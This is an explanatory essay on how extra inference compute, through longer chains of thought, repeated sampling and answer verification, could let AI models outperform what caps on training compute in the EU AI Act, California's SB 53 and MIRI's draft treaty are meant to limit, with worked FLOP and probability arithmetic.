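# Inference compute as a way past caps on AI training compute

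## What a training cap counts and what it leaves out

A training cap is a rule that forbids, or places duties on, AI models whose training takes more than a set amount of computation. The European Union and California both have such rules in force, and several draft treaties would go further and ban training above a chosen size. All of them cover the computation used to train a model (training compute) but set no limit on the computation used to run it afterwards (inference compute). This omission mattered little when a model used about the same small amount of computation on every answer. It matters more now that a model can do better without further training by reasoning about a problem for a long time or attempting it many times.

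### Why the limit falls on training

Most people who propose caps would rather limit a model's capabilities than its training compute. But as *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* points out, developers learn a model's capabilities only after training it, and by then a dangerous model may be impossible to contain. Developers can estimate the size of a training run beforehand, so a regulator can limit it in advance. The paper comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and discusses a treaty the team drafted to that end.

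*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) bases its general case for the measure mainly on scaling laws, the regular pattern by which a model's errors in predicting text shrink as training compute grows. Smaller errors have tended to go with greater capability. Training compute is also easy to calculate, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without learning a developer's secrets. It also rises with cost, so a rule based on it falls on companies that can afford the burden. Large runs are hard to hide as well. The treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), calls verification practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

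Heim and Koessler would use a training-compute threshold as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and they advise against letting it alone decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. MIRI would use it to forbid training outright. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error under MIRI's approach, because the ban's only purpose is to stop such models from being trained. With a filter, the same error means regulators lose some scrutiny.

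Everyone involved agrees that training compute becomes a less accurate proxy for capability over time. Better algorithms and data reduce the training compute that a given capability requires. The estimate MIRI used puts this reduction at about a factor of three per year, and more recent data suggest it is faster. Regulators can respond by lowering the threshold from time to time, and MIRI's draft would also restrict research into such improvements, but neither measure covers what happens after training ends.

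### Amounts and rates

The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a machine works. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. A week at that speed comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

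A cap in FLOP limits the total computation in a training run, however long the run takes. Even a slow machine can eventually reach any total, so drafters who worry about hidden training add a limit on speed. In MIRI's treaty, any group of connected chips faster than 16 of Nvidia's H100s must be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s working at full speed would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and 730 days to perform 10^24. Real training runs fall well short of full speed. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models, assumes 50% of full speed in its worked examples, and at that rate 10^24 FLOP would take four years.

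Unlike limits on total training compute, limits on computing speed also affect inference, because the same chips can train a model or run one. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, required owners to report computing clusters above a certain speed. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has proposed capping training at 10^27 FLOP and the speed of running a model at 10^20 FLOP/s.

### Where training ends

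Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, divides the making and use of a model into three stages. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict the next token (a piece of text, often part of a word). Post-training then refines the model. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In deployment, people use the model, and its parameters (the numbers that training adjusted) stay fixed.

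The important boundary for a training cap is between post-training and deployment. The treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets this boundary by defining a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. Running a model, for however long, changes no parameters, so it doesn't count as training.

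It was once reasonable to count only pre-training. Writers from the research group Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind recall that it made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators ignore the rest, since fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. That advice soon became outdated as developers expanded reasoning training, the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through problems at length. In 2025, the Epoch AI and DeepMind writers estimated that it was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months. By Ord's account, xAI used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on pre-training, so a rule that counted only pre-training would have missed about half of the model's training compute.

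### The arithmetic of one capped model

Two approximations are enough to compare the cost of making a model with the cost of using it. Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. Training compute C is then about

C ≈ 6ND

which is also the formula that the Commission offers developers for large language models of the dense type, where every parameter takes part in processing every token. The six has a simple origin. To predict a token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, 2N operations in all. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error, at roughly twice the cost, 4N. A finished model needs only the forward step, so each token it reads or writes costs about 2N.

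Now suppose that a developer trains a model right at a cap of 10^24 FLOP, with 20 training tokens for each parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model out of a fixed training budget. Substituting D = 20N gives

10^24 ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

and so N is about 9 × 10^10, or 90 billion parameters, and D about 1.8 trillion tokens. Each token the model writes costs about 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP. A chain of thought (the intermediate text a model writes on the way to an answer) might run to a few thousand tokens. Allow a million, several long books' worth of reasoning on one problem, and the bill is 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a five-millionth of the training run. At full speed a single H100 could perform that many operations in about three minutes, against 32 years for the training. A billion tokens on one problem would still come to only 0.02% of the training run. The model would have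 to write about 5.5 trillion tokens before its use had consumed as much computation as its training.

The figure of 2N leaves out the computation a standard language model uses to process the earlier text as it writes each token, which grows with the length of that text. In a single chain of a million tokens, this extra computation can exceed all the rest and bring the total to one or two millionths of the compute used in the training run. Splitting the million tokens across many shorter attempts avoids most of the extra computation.

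Developers who expect heavy use often reduce the compute needed per token by training a smaller model on far more text than the rule of thumb suggests. One of the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which is 60,000 tokens for each parameter. If the developer in our example went from 20 tokens per parameter to 2,000, the same 10^24 FLOP would yield a model of about 9 billion parameters, and each token it generated would take a tenth as much compute. The smaller model might well be weaker on a single answer. But a cap on C leaves this choice to the developer, so it does not limit how much compute each later token takes.

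### The thresholds in law and in draft

The table separates thresholds that trigger duties from those that would prohibit training. Only the first two rows are law today.

| Rule | Threshold in training FLOP | Effect of crossing it | Status in late 2026 | Inference at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties to notify, evaluate and reduce risk | In force | No limit; a voluntary code asks developers to consider it |
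| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency duties | In force | Outside the count |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reporting to the government | Revoked | Outside the count |
| MIRI draft treaty, monitored | 10^22 | Advance approval and monitoring | Proposal | No limit |
| MIRI draft treaty, all training | 10^24 | Prohibition | Proposal | No limit |
| MIRI draft treaty, post-training | 10^23 | Prohibition | Proposal | No limit; older models stay in use |

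Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which the European Commission explains as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Its provider must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand access to a model and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

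The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and France and Germany wanted it raised, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) found that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to exceed the threshold. In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed 10^25 as the figure in force. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have the duties that apply above the threshold. Critics mostly complain that it covers too many models. But inference scaling is a reason to worry about models below the threshold, and raising it would leave more models there.

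The Commission's counting rules include some inference. If a developer uses a model to generate 100 samples and keeps the best ten as private training data, the computation for all 100 counts toward the total for the model trained on those ten. It would not count if the samples were generated for a customer instead. When a smaller model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, developers don't have to include the teacher's training in the smaller model's total.

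California's law, SB 53, sets a higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP but draws a similar boundary. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the total as including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General change by regulation which developers it covered. According to the California Assembly analysis, amendments removed that power and instead had the California Department of Technology make annual recommendations to the Legislature. If a model below the threshold turned out to be dangerous when run at great length, covering it would therefore probably require a new statute.

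MIRI's draft is by far the strictest of the six rows, and its prohibition would have covered models that were already ordinary in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, an openly released Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) collects other treaty proposals, whose thresholds run from 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^25. The MIRI team would still let people use models from before the agreement, since many can already be downloaded and no treaty could recall them. People could therefore use more inference compute on any surviving model from before the ban, including models with far more training than the treaty would permit again, and not just on the 90-billion-parameter model worked out above. Inspectors would check whether monitored chips are running existing models or training new ones, and large-scale inference on an old model would pass that check. The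 MIRI team also says that the effect of inference compute on performance is uncertain.

### What the EU code adds

Ansari classes the EU Act as not addressing inference, which is right for the text of the threshold, but the accompanying code of practice does address it. Developers can follow this voluntary code as one way to show they comply with the Act. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, signatories accept that risk assessments should take account of the computing resources available at inference time. They may also use a rise in inference compute as a trigger for new tests, alongside triggers such as elapsed time or wider user access. An appendix on drawing out a model's full abilities gives adjusting test-time (inference) compute as one example of proper method. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*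 (2025) found that some tests for dangerous capabilities already do this, with flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and results over five attempts in tests on chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

This is sensible, because a developer who tests a model on one quick attempt will underestimate what a patient user can get out of it. But the chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and models usually enter that class by crossing 10^25 FLOP in training. A model below that threshold can use any amount of inference compute without these provisions applying, unless the Commission designates it on other grounds.

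Heim and Koessler say one advantage of using training compute is that developers can hardly evade a threshold by training less, because a model with less training is generally weaker. This holds when both models use the same amount of compute on each task. Ord cites an estimate that ten times more inference compute can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training, though often only over a few orders of magnitude. For the example model, generating ten million tokens instead of one million still uses about two millionths of the compute the cap allows for training. It is therefore unclear how far a training cap limits what a model can do if the model can use more compute on each task.

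## Longer reasoning by a single model

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to have one model write a longer chain of thought before it answers. In 2022 researchers found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question improved a model's answers. The gains became much larger once developers trained models to reason at length. OpenAI announced the first well-known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and described its training in detail, which OpenAI had not done for o1.

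### How a model learns to reason at length

A language model generates each token with one pass through the network, which takes about the same amount of arithmetic every time. One pass may not be enough to solve a hard problem, but each token the model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the model can work out an intermediate result, write it down and continue from there. Writing 10,000 tokens gives the model 10,000 passes to work on the problem, without any change to the network.

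Pre-training gives a model little practice at this, because people seldom write down their false starts. DeepSeek provided that practice through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a pre-trained model without worked examples of reasoning. For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model generated 16 attempts. A program compared the mathematical answers with the known ones and ran the code against test cases. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning appeared between the required markers, but not on the content of the reasoning.

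The training algorithm then compared the 16 attempts with one another. It gave each attempt an "advantage", calculated from the attempt's reward r:

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The model learns only from questions it gets right in some attempts and wrong in others, because when all 16 attempts earn the same reward, their advantages are all zero.

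This procedure strengthens any habit that makes right answers more likely. These habits turned out to include checking results, breaking problems into parts, and going back to try a different approach. R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, although no reward depended on length. An intermediate version stopped partway through an algebra problem, wrote "Wait, wait", and worked through it again from the start. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

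R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For the released R1, DeepSeek added several thousand examples of readable reasoning and a reward for staying in one language. The language reward slightly lowered performance.

### How users set the budget

Developers now let users choose how much a model reasons. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues could set a maximum number of reasoning tokens for Anthropic's Claude models, such as 1,024 or 4,096, while OpenAI's models offered "low", "medium" and "high" settings. Newer models offer a wider range of levels. For *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a test of visual perception, researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at effort levels from "none" to "xhigh".

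These settings control the amount of computation only loosely. Gema and colleagues found that models wrote more when asked for more, but the requested and actual lengths were only modestly correlated. A model may stop early on an easy question at any setting.

According to lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, o1 worked for seconds and its successor o3 for minutes. A later model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad worked for hours. The longest runs now last days or weeks and rely on a scaffold, software that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and keeps track of its work.

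### Reading a log-x chart

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a chart of its AIME accuracy against the inference compute it used. The points lay close to a straight line, which looks like steady progress. But the horizontal axis was logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplied the compute by the same factor. A straight line on such a chart means that

score = a + b × log10(compute)

Suppose a hypothetical model scores 30% when run at $1 per task and gains 15 points with every tenfold increase in spending. It would score 45% at $10, 60% at $100 and 75% at $1,000. The first 15-point gain costs an extra $9 per task, and the last costs an extra $900. Each additional percentage point raises the cost per task by about 17%.

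Ord named these "log-x charts" in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) and argued that they had impressed people too much. Brute force typically needs exponentially more compute to keep improving. For example, running a model many times on the same problem and keeping the best answer gives a similar line, nearly straight between scores of about 20% and 80%. OpenAI had left the numbers off its compute axis, so Ord could not tell how much better o1 was than brute force, though he guessed that it was better.

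Moving the whole line to the left reduces the compute needed for every score by a constant factor, which Ord doesn't consider great progress when the compute needed grows exponentially. He would be more impressed by a steeper line or a higher plateau. If the invented model gained 30 points per tenfold increase, going from 30% to 75% would take about 32 times the compute instead of 1,000 times. Ord's example of a steep line was human performance. On a chart of machine-learning research tasks by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, people gained more from extra time than the models did. In a July 2026 note, METR (2026) still draws the returns to extra spending as flattening sooner for AI agents than for humans, and says this is accurate for most tasks today but could change.

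Some of the rising cost may come from larger tasks, just as a person charges twice as much for a job that takes twice as long. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research expects a model's costs to rise in proportion to the length of the task at first, and faster only as the model nears the limit of its ability. Data from *More compute, more capability*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), fit the first part of this. Across 289 tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity, the fewest tokens that any model needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A benchmark that mixes short and long tasks can therefore produce a straight line on a plot with a logarithmic x-axis, even if the model wastes no compute.

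Few users would spend $1,000 to raise an average score from 60% to 75%, but someone with one important problem might. Gwern, a writer, made this point in a January 2025 comment on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, arguing that the hardest problems are also the most valuable and that there is little to gain from solving problems other models already solve. Gwern nonetheless expected gains from search to level off quickly, after which further progress would need a better model.

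For a training cap, the few expensive successes matter more than the average. An attacker who needs one working exploit has to pay for it only once. The price will also fall. Ord estimated in early 2025 that better algorithms and cheaper chips together cut the cost of a given result about fourfold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $1,000 would cost $1 five years later. Cheaper chips accounted for a factor of only about 1.4 a year, so if a treaty stopped research on algorithms, as MIRI's draft intends, the same fall would take about 20 years.

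### Scaling beyond the budgets used in training

Spending more on inference helps only as far as the line continues. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), James Tillman, a researcher at Forethought, argues that how far it continues depends on how the developer trained the model. If a model's chains of thought never exceeded 100,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, it may improve with longer reasoning only up to that length. Or it may keep improving at a million tokens, or even a billion. Tillman calls this second case compute extrapolation.

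Tillman counts improvement as extrapolation when it occurs beyond T, the compute per task such that 99% of all training compute went to tasks that used T or less. The largest amount used on any training task would be a poor threshold, since a single unusually long task would move it. If a developer used 10^17 FLOP on each of ten million tasks and 10^21 on one more, the last task took only 0.1% of the total, so T is still 10^17. Tillman says that 98% or 99.9% would work about as well, because the aim is to find the task size above which the model learned almost nothing.

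Two numbers then describe how well a model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of T at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the gains beyond T with those the earlier trend would predict. If f is the curve fitted to performance below T, the slope at a larger amount of compute C is the number p for which

actual performance = f(T) + p × [f(C) − f(T)]

Suppose the invented model above scores 60% at T, and its earlier trend predicts 75% at ten times T. If it scores 67.5% there instead, the slope is 0.5, and a further 15 points would take 100 times as much compute rather than 10 times. If its score then stays at 67.5% however much more compute it uses, the ceiling is about ten times T. Tillman thinks many tasks will have no absolute ceiling, or one between a thousand and a million times T.

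Tillman puts o1 and R1 among the models that did not extrapolate, and says that developers began to master extrapolation only within the past twelve months, perhaps only in some domains. There is good evidence that early models did not extrapolate. In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave several open reasoning models up to 32,000 tokens per problem on the 2025 AIME, about one and a half to two times their training budgets. Raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens brought almost no improvement. R1-Zero's training record is harder to interpret. DeepSeek limited each attempt to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, then doubled the limit. Accuracy and response length both jumped when the limit changed. The model may have needed practice at the new length, or the old limit may have been cutting off reasoning it could already use.

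Setlur and colleagues also explain when extrapolation should be possible. If a model makes k independent guesses within one chain of thought, each wrong with probability p, and always recognises a right answer, it fails with probability p^k. If p is 0.8, one guess succeeds 20% of the time, ten guesses 89% and twenty guesses 99%. A model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones stays at 20% however many guesses it makes. Longer reasoning therefore helps most on problems where the model can check an answer more easily than find one.

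The team tested this with a small language model on two tasks. The first was the Countdown game, in which the model had to combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. Such an equation is much easier to check than to find. After training with budgets of 512 to 1,024 tokens, the model kept improving at 8 to 16 times those budgets. The second task was multiplying long numbers without tools. The model was poor at checking its own multiplications, and 16 times the compute raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. When the researchers first taught it to verify them, it kept improving beyond its training budget on this task too. They then used the same ideas to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters on contest mathematics, with at most 16,000 tokens per attempt, and it continued to improve up to 32,000.

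That ceiling is modest, and the evidence for much higher ones in 2026 is less direct. AISI found that about 8% of the tasks in its cybersecurity suite were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and that the latest models scored higher still with more than 100 million. Newer models also gained more than older ones from the same increase in budget. Either better extrapolation or training on longer tasks, which raises T itself, would produce this pattern. Outsiders can't tell which is responsible, because developers don't publish how they divide training compute among tasks. AISI also used some of the extra compute for separate attempts rather than longer reasoning.

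The gains also vary by domain, much as Setlur and colleagues' account predicts. AISI saw the largest gains on tasks where a model can check its work by running code or testing an exploit. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model plateaued within its usual budget. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also found that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every release period it covered. Tillman's thousandfold ceilings therefore remain a forecast for most tasks.

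### What extrapolation does to a training cap

If a model can't extrapolate beyond the reasoning lengths it was trained on, a training cap also limits how much inference is useful, because training it to reason at greater length uses compute that counts toward the cap. Take a model of about 90 billion parameters under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and suppose its developer sets aside a tenth of the cap, 10^23 FLOP, for reinforcement learning. MIRI's draft treaty would ban post-training above the same amount. For a model with N parameters, each token in an attempt takes about 2N operations to generate and another 6N to learn from, or roughly 7 × 10^11 FLOP in total here. The budget then covers about 140 billion tokens.

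R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. With 140 billion tokens, that many attempts could average about 26,000 tokens each. The developer could train on million-token attempts instead, but the cap would limit it to about 140,000 of them, less than 3% as many. If the model couldn't make good use of chains of thought longer than those it was trained on, a user who later gave it a billion tokens for one chain of thought would waste nearly all of them.

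Extrapolation loosens this limit. With a ceiling of 1,000 times the training length, the model trained on 26,000-token attempts would keep improving up to 26 million tokens. Writing that many tokens would take about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, or five millionths of the cap, not counting the extra compute needed to process a long text. No rule based on total training compute would distinguish this model from one that stops improving at 26,000 tokens, because both could be trained with the same 10^24 FLOP.

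Safety tests also become harder. If a model keeps improving when it reasons for longer than it did in training, a test at its longest training budget will miss its best performance. Testers then have to allow more reasoning on each task, and keep increasing the budget until the score stops rising.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

More reasoning can also make answers worse. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites several studies in which accuracy rises with the length of reasoning and then falls.

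Gema and colleagues built tasks to provoke this decline. In one, they told a model that it had, for example, an apple and an orange, and asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always two. They inserted one to five distractions between the description and the question, such as irrelevant statements about probability or pieces of Python code, and wrote 2,500 questions with each kind. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time. When it reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the numerical distractions and to about 80% with the code. In its written reasoning, it considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details.

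The researchers varied reasoning length in two ways. In the first setup, they requested larger budgets. In the second, they let each model choose its own length, sampled five answers to every question and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell the most, from 70% to 30% with five numerical distractions, but only in the second setup. The long reasoning there may have been a symptom of confusion, since a model that gets confused on an attempt is likely to write more. Opus 4 got worse in both setups, which is stronger evidence that the length itself did harm. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and with the code distractions it improved when given larger budgets. The team found no decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks.

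Newer models still have this problem. *CaveBench* (November 2026), a test of reasoning about physical apparatus from images, compared low and high effort on the same 200 questions. High effort raised the accuracy of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered that of Google's Gemini from 15.5% to 8.0%. Even Sol did worse at high effort on some kinds of apparatus. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums but fell from 70% to 50% on a task about stress in transparent materials, though each had only ten questions, so the fall amounts to two questions.

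More often, extra effort brings very little improvement. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, raising GPT-5.5's effort from "none" to "xhigh" increased the cost per question almost a hundredfold, while accuracy rose from 2.4% to 10.6%, or from two correct answers out of 85 to nine. Spending 31 times as much on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not make it more accurate. The models were failing to pick out the relevant details in the images, and more reasoning could not supply the details they missed. Results also depend on how hard the task is. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what people believe and know. More effort made no significant difference on the simpler sets of questions, and long reasoning did harm only on the most complex.

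*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured the effect by asking models for an answer at successive points in their chains of thought. Across six models, 41% to 74% of the reasoning was redundant by this measure, and final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points below its peak. Some of that gap may come from picking the highest point on a noisy curve after the fact.

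A user can avoid much of this harm by choosing a lower reasoning setting, so it offers a regulator little protection. But it does show that longer reasoning has limited benefits on some tasks, so more tokens won't make a weak model strong at every task.

Time also limits a single chain of thought, because the model must finish each token before it can begin the next. At 100 tokens per second, a chain of a million tokens takes almost three hours and a chain of a billion takes nearly four months, however many chips the user owns. Anyone who wants to use a billion tokens on a problem within a week has to run many chains in parallel.

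## Many attempts, selection and search

Parallel chains of thought are useful even when they are independent of one another. In repeated sampling, a user gives a model the same task many times and keeps one of the attempts. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random. The method needs no extra training and works with any language model, including those not trained to reason at length. Its success depends on whether any attempt is right and whether the user can tell which one.

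### Coverage on one task

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, coverage is 1% with one attempt, 63% with 100 and 99.3% with 500. At 10,000 tokens each, 500 attempts by the 90-billion-parameter example model would take less than a millionth of the compute used to train it.

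If p is 0, coverage stays at 0 no matter how many attempts the model makes. In fact p is rarely 0, since a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, but one in a trillion is effectively 0. Larger but still small values can mislead safety testers. If p is 0.01%, a model has a 37% chance of failing 10,000 times in a row, and a tester who saw this might conclude that it can't do the task. A user who made 100,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

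### Why the average rises more slowly

On a single hard task, coverage rises from 10% to 95% when the number of attempts grows about 28-fold. Average coverage over a benchmark rises much more slowly because the tasks differ in difficulty. For three tasks with success rates per attempt of 50%, 1% and 0.01%, average coverage is 17% with one attempt, 37% with ten, 55% with 100, 70% with 1,000 and 88% with 10,000. The easy task is almost certain to be solved within ten attempts. After that, the middle task accounts for most of the gain up to 1,000 attempts, and the hard one accounts for the rest. With attempts plotted on a logarithmic axis, the average is close to a straight line, although the curve for each individual task is not.

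*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the shape of this curve. After k attempts, the tasks still unsolved are mostly those with p below about 1/k, so the curve depends on how many very hard tasks there are. If the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the unsolved share eventually falls in proportion to k^−b. With b = 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on 128 competition mathematics problems with Pythia, a family of small open models. The failure rate fell exponentially on each problem, while the average across problems followed a power law. In tests on synthetic data, forecasting the curve from an estimated distribution of difficulty worked equally well with 100 to 10,000 times less inference compute. A safety tester could use the same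 method to estimate what a much larger budget would achieve.

Ignoring how much problems vary in difficulty leads to large errors in estimating coverage, the share of problems solved at least once. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that solved 27% of competition mathematics problems per attempt on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

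### Large Language Monkeys

The founding measurement of repeated sampling in language models is by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*. The title refers to the idea that a monkey typing at random for ever would eventually produce any given text. The team used five sets of problems:

- 128 school-level mathematics word problems (GSM8K)
- 128 harder ones from competitions (MATH)
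- 130 problems stated in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs (MiniF2F)
- competitive programming problems (CodeContests)
- real faults and requests from open-source software projects (SWE-bench Lite)

On the first four, Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters made 10,000 attempts at every problem. On SWE-bench Lite, where an attempt can involve many rounds of reading and editing files, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250.

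Coverage rose on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. The gains were proportionally largest for very weak models. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on the programming problems, and a Pythia model with only 160 million parameters went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. But none of the Pythia models solved a single programming problem in 10,000 attempts. The team suspected that the models' training data contained too little code.

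The mathematics figures may overstate how often the models reasoned correctly, because an attempt counted as correct if its final answer was right, and a model can reach a short answer by luck. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought behind correct GSM8K answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found that over 90% were sound. They did not check the reasoning of the tiny Pythia model, whose 57% probably includes more lucky guesses.

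They also compared the two Llama models at equal inference compute. The smaller model had higher coverage on three of the four sets, since it could make more attempts. On the fourth, competitive programming, the larger model was almost always better. More attempts therefore don't always make up for a smaller model, even when the user can recognise every correct answer.

### Choosing one attempt

Coverage is only an upper limit on what a user gets, because the user still needs a way to pick the right attempt. The simplest method is a majority vote, which takes the most common final answer. A learned scorer, often called a reward model, is trained to rate answers, and the user keeps the one it rates highest. Unit tests run a program on sample inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows.

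For SWE-bench Lite, CodeContests and the Lean problems, Brown and colleagues could check answers with tests or a proof checker, so higher coverage meant more solved problems. The word problems had no such check. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 increased coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best result from voting or a reward model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The model produced a right answer to nearly every problem, but these methods selected a wrong one for most of them.

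Majority voting stops improving accuracy once there are enough votes to identify the model's most common answer. Suppose the right answer appears in 30% of attempts and no wrong answer appears in more than 20%. With enough votes, the right answer nearly always wins. But if one wrong answer appears in 40% of attempts, that answer nearly always wins, and adding votes makes the error more likely. *OMIBench* (2026) reports that on its olympiad problems, which have several images each, accuracy rose roughly steadily with each doubling from one vote to 16. But voting on an agent's next action can lower its success rate. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), success on live web tasks fell from 22.6% with one candidate action per step to 15.1% with 20, probably because differently worded versions of the same action split the vote.

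*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in ten recent models working on search, coding, reasoning and tool use. More attempts raised coverage, but the models often failed to identify their own correct attempts.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

A verifier is any test, proof checker or model that judges whether an attempt is correct. Unit tests and model judges sometimes pass wrong answers. Let f be the chance that a wrong attempt passes, and assume that every right attempt passes. On each attempt, the model then produces a right answer that passes with probability p and a wrong one that passes with probability f(1 − p). A user who submits the first attempt to pass will be right with probability

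p / (p + f(1 − p))

Making more attempts raises the chance that at least one passes, but not the chance that a passing attempt is right. If p and f are both 1%, only about half of the passing attempts are right. The table applies Iyengar's exact formula to a task with p = 1%.

| Attempts | No wrong answers pass | f = 0.1% | f = 1% | f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
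| 100 | 63.4% | 60.9% | 43.5% | 9.2% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 90.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| No limit | 100% | 91.0% | 50.3% | 9.2% |

Harder tasks need stricter verifiers. If p were 0.01% and f were still 1%, only about 1% of the passing attempts would be right. But an imperfect verifier does little harm when there are few attempts. Iyengar proves that, over k attempts, it lowers the chance of success by at most k × f compared with a verifier that never passes a wrong answer. With f = 0.1% and ten attempts, the chance of success falls by at most one percentage point.

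Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this ceiling matters in practice. They took two sets of short programming exercises, used the original unit tests as the verifier, and ran the programs that passed on far more thorough hidden tests. Of these, programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. As a result, several weaker models could not match a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

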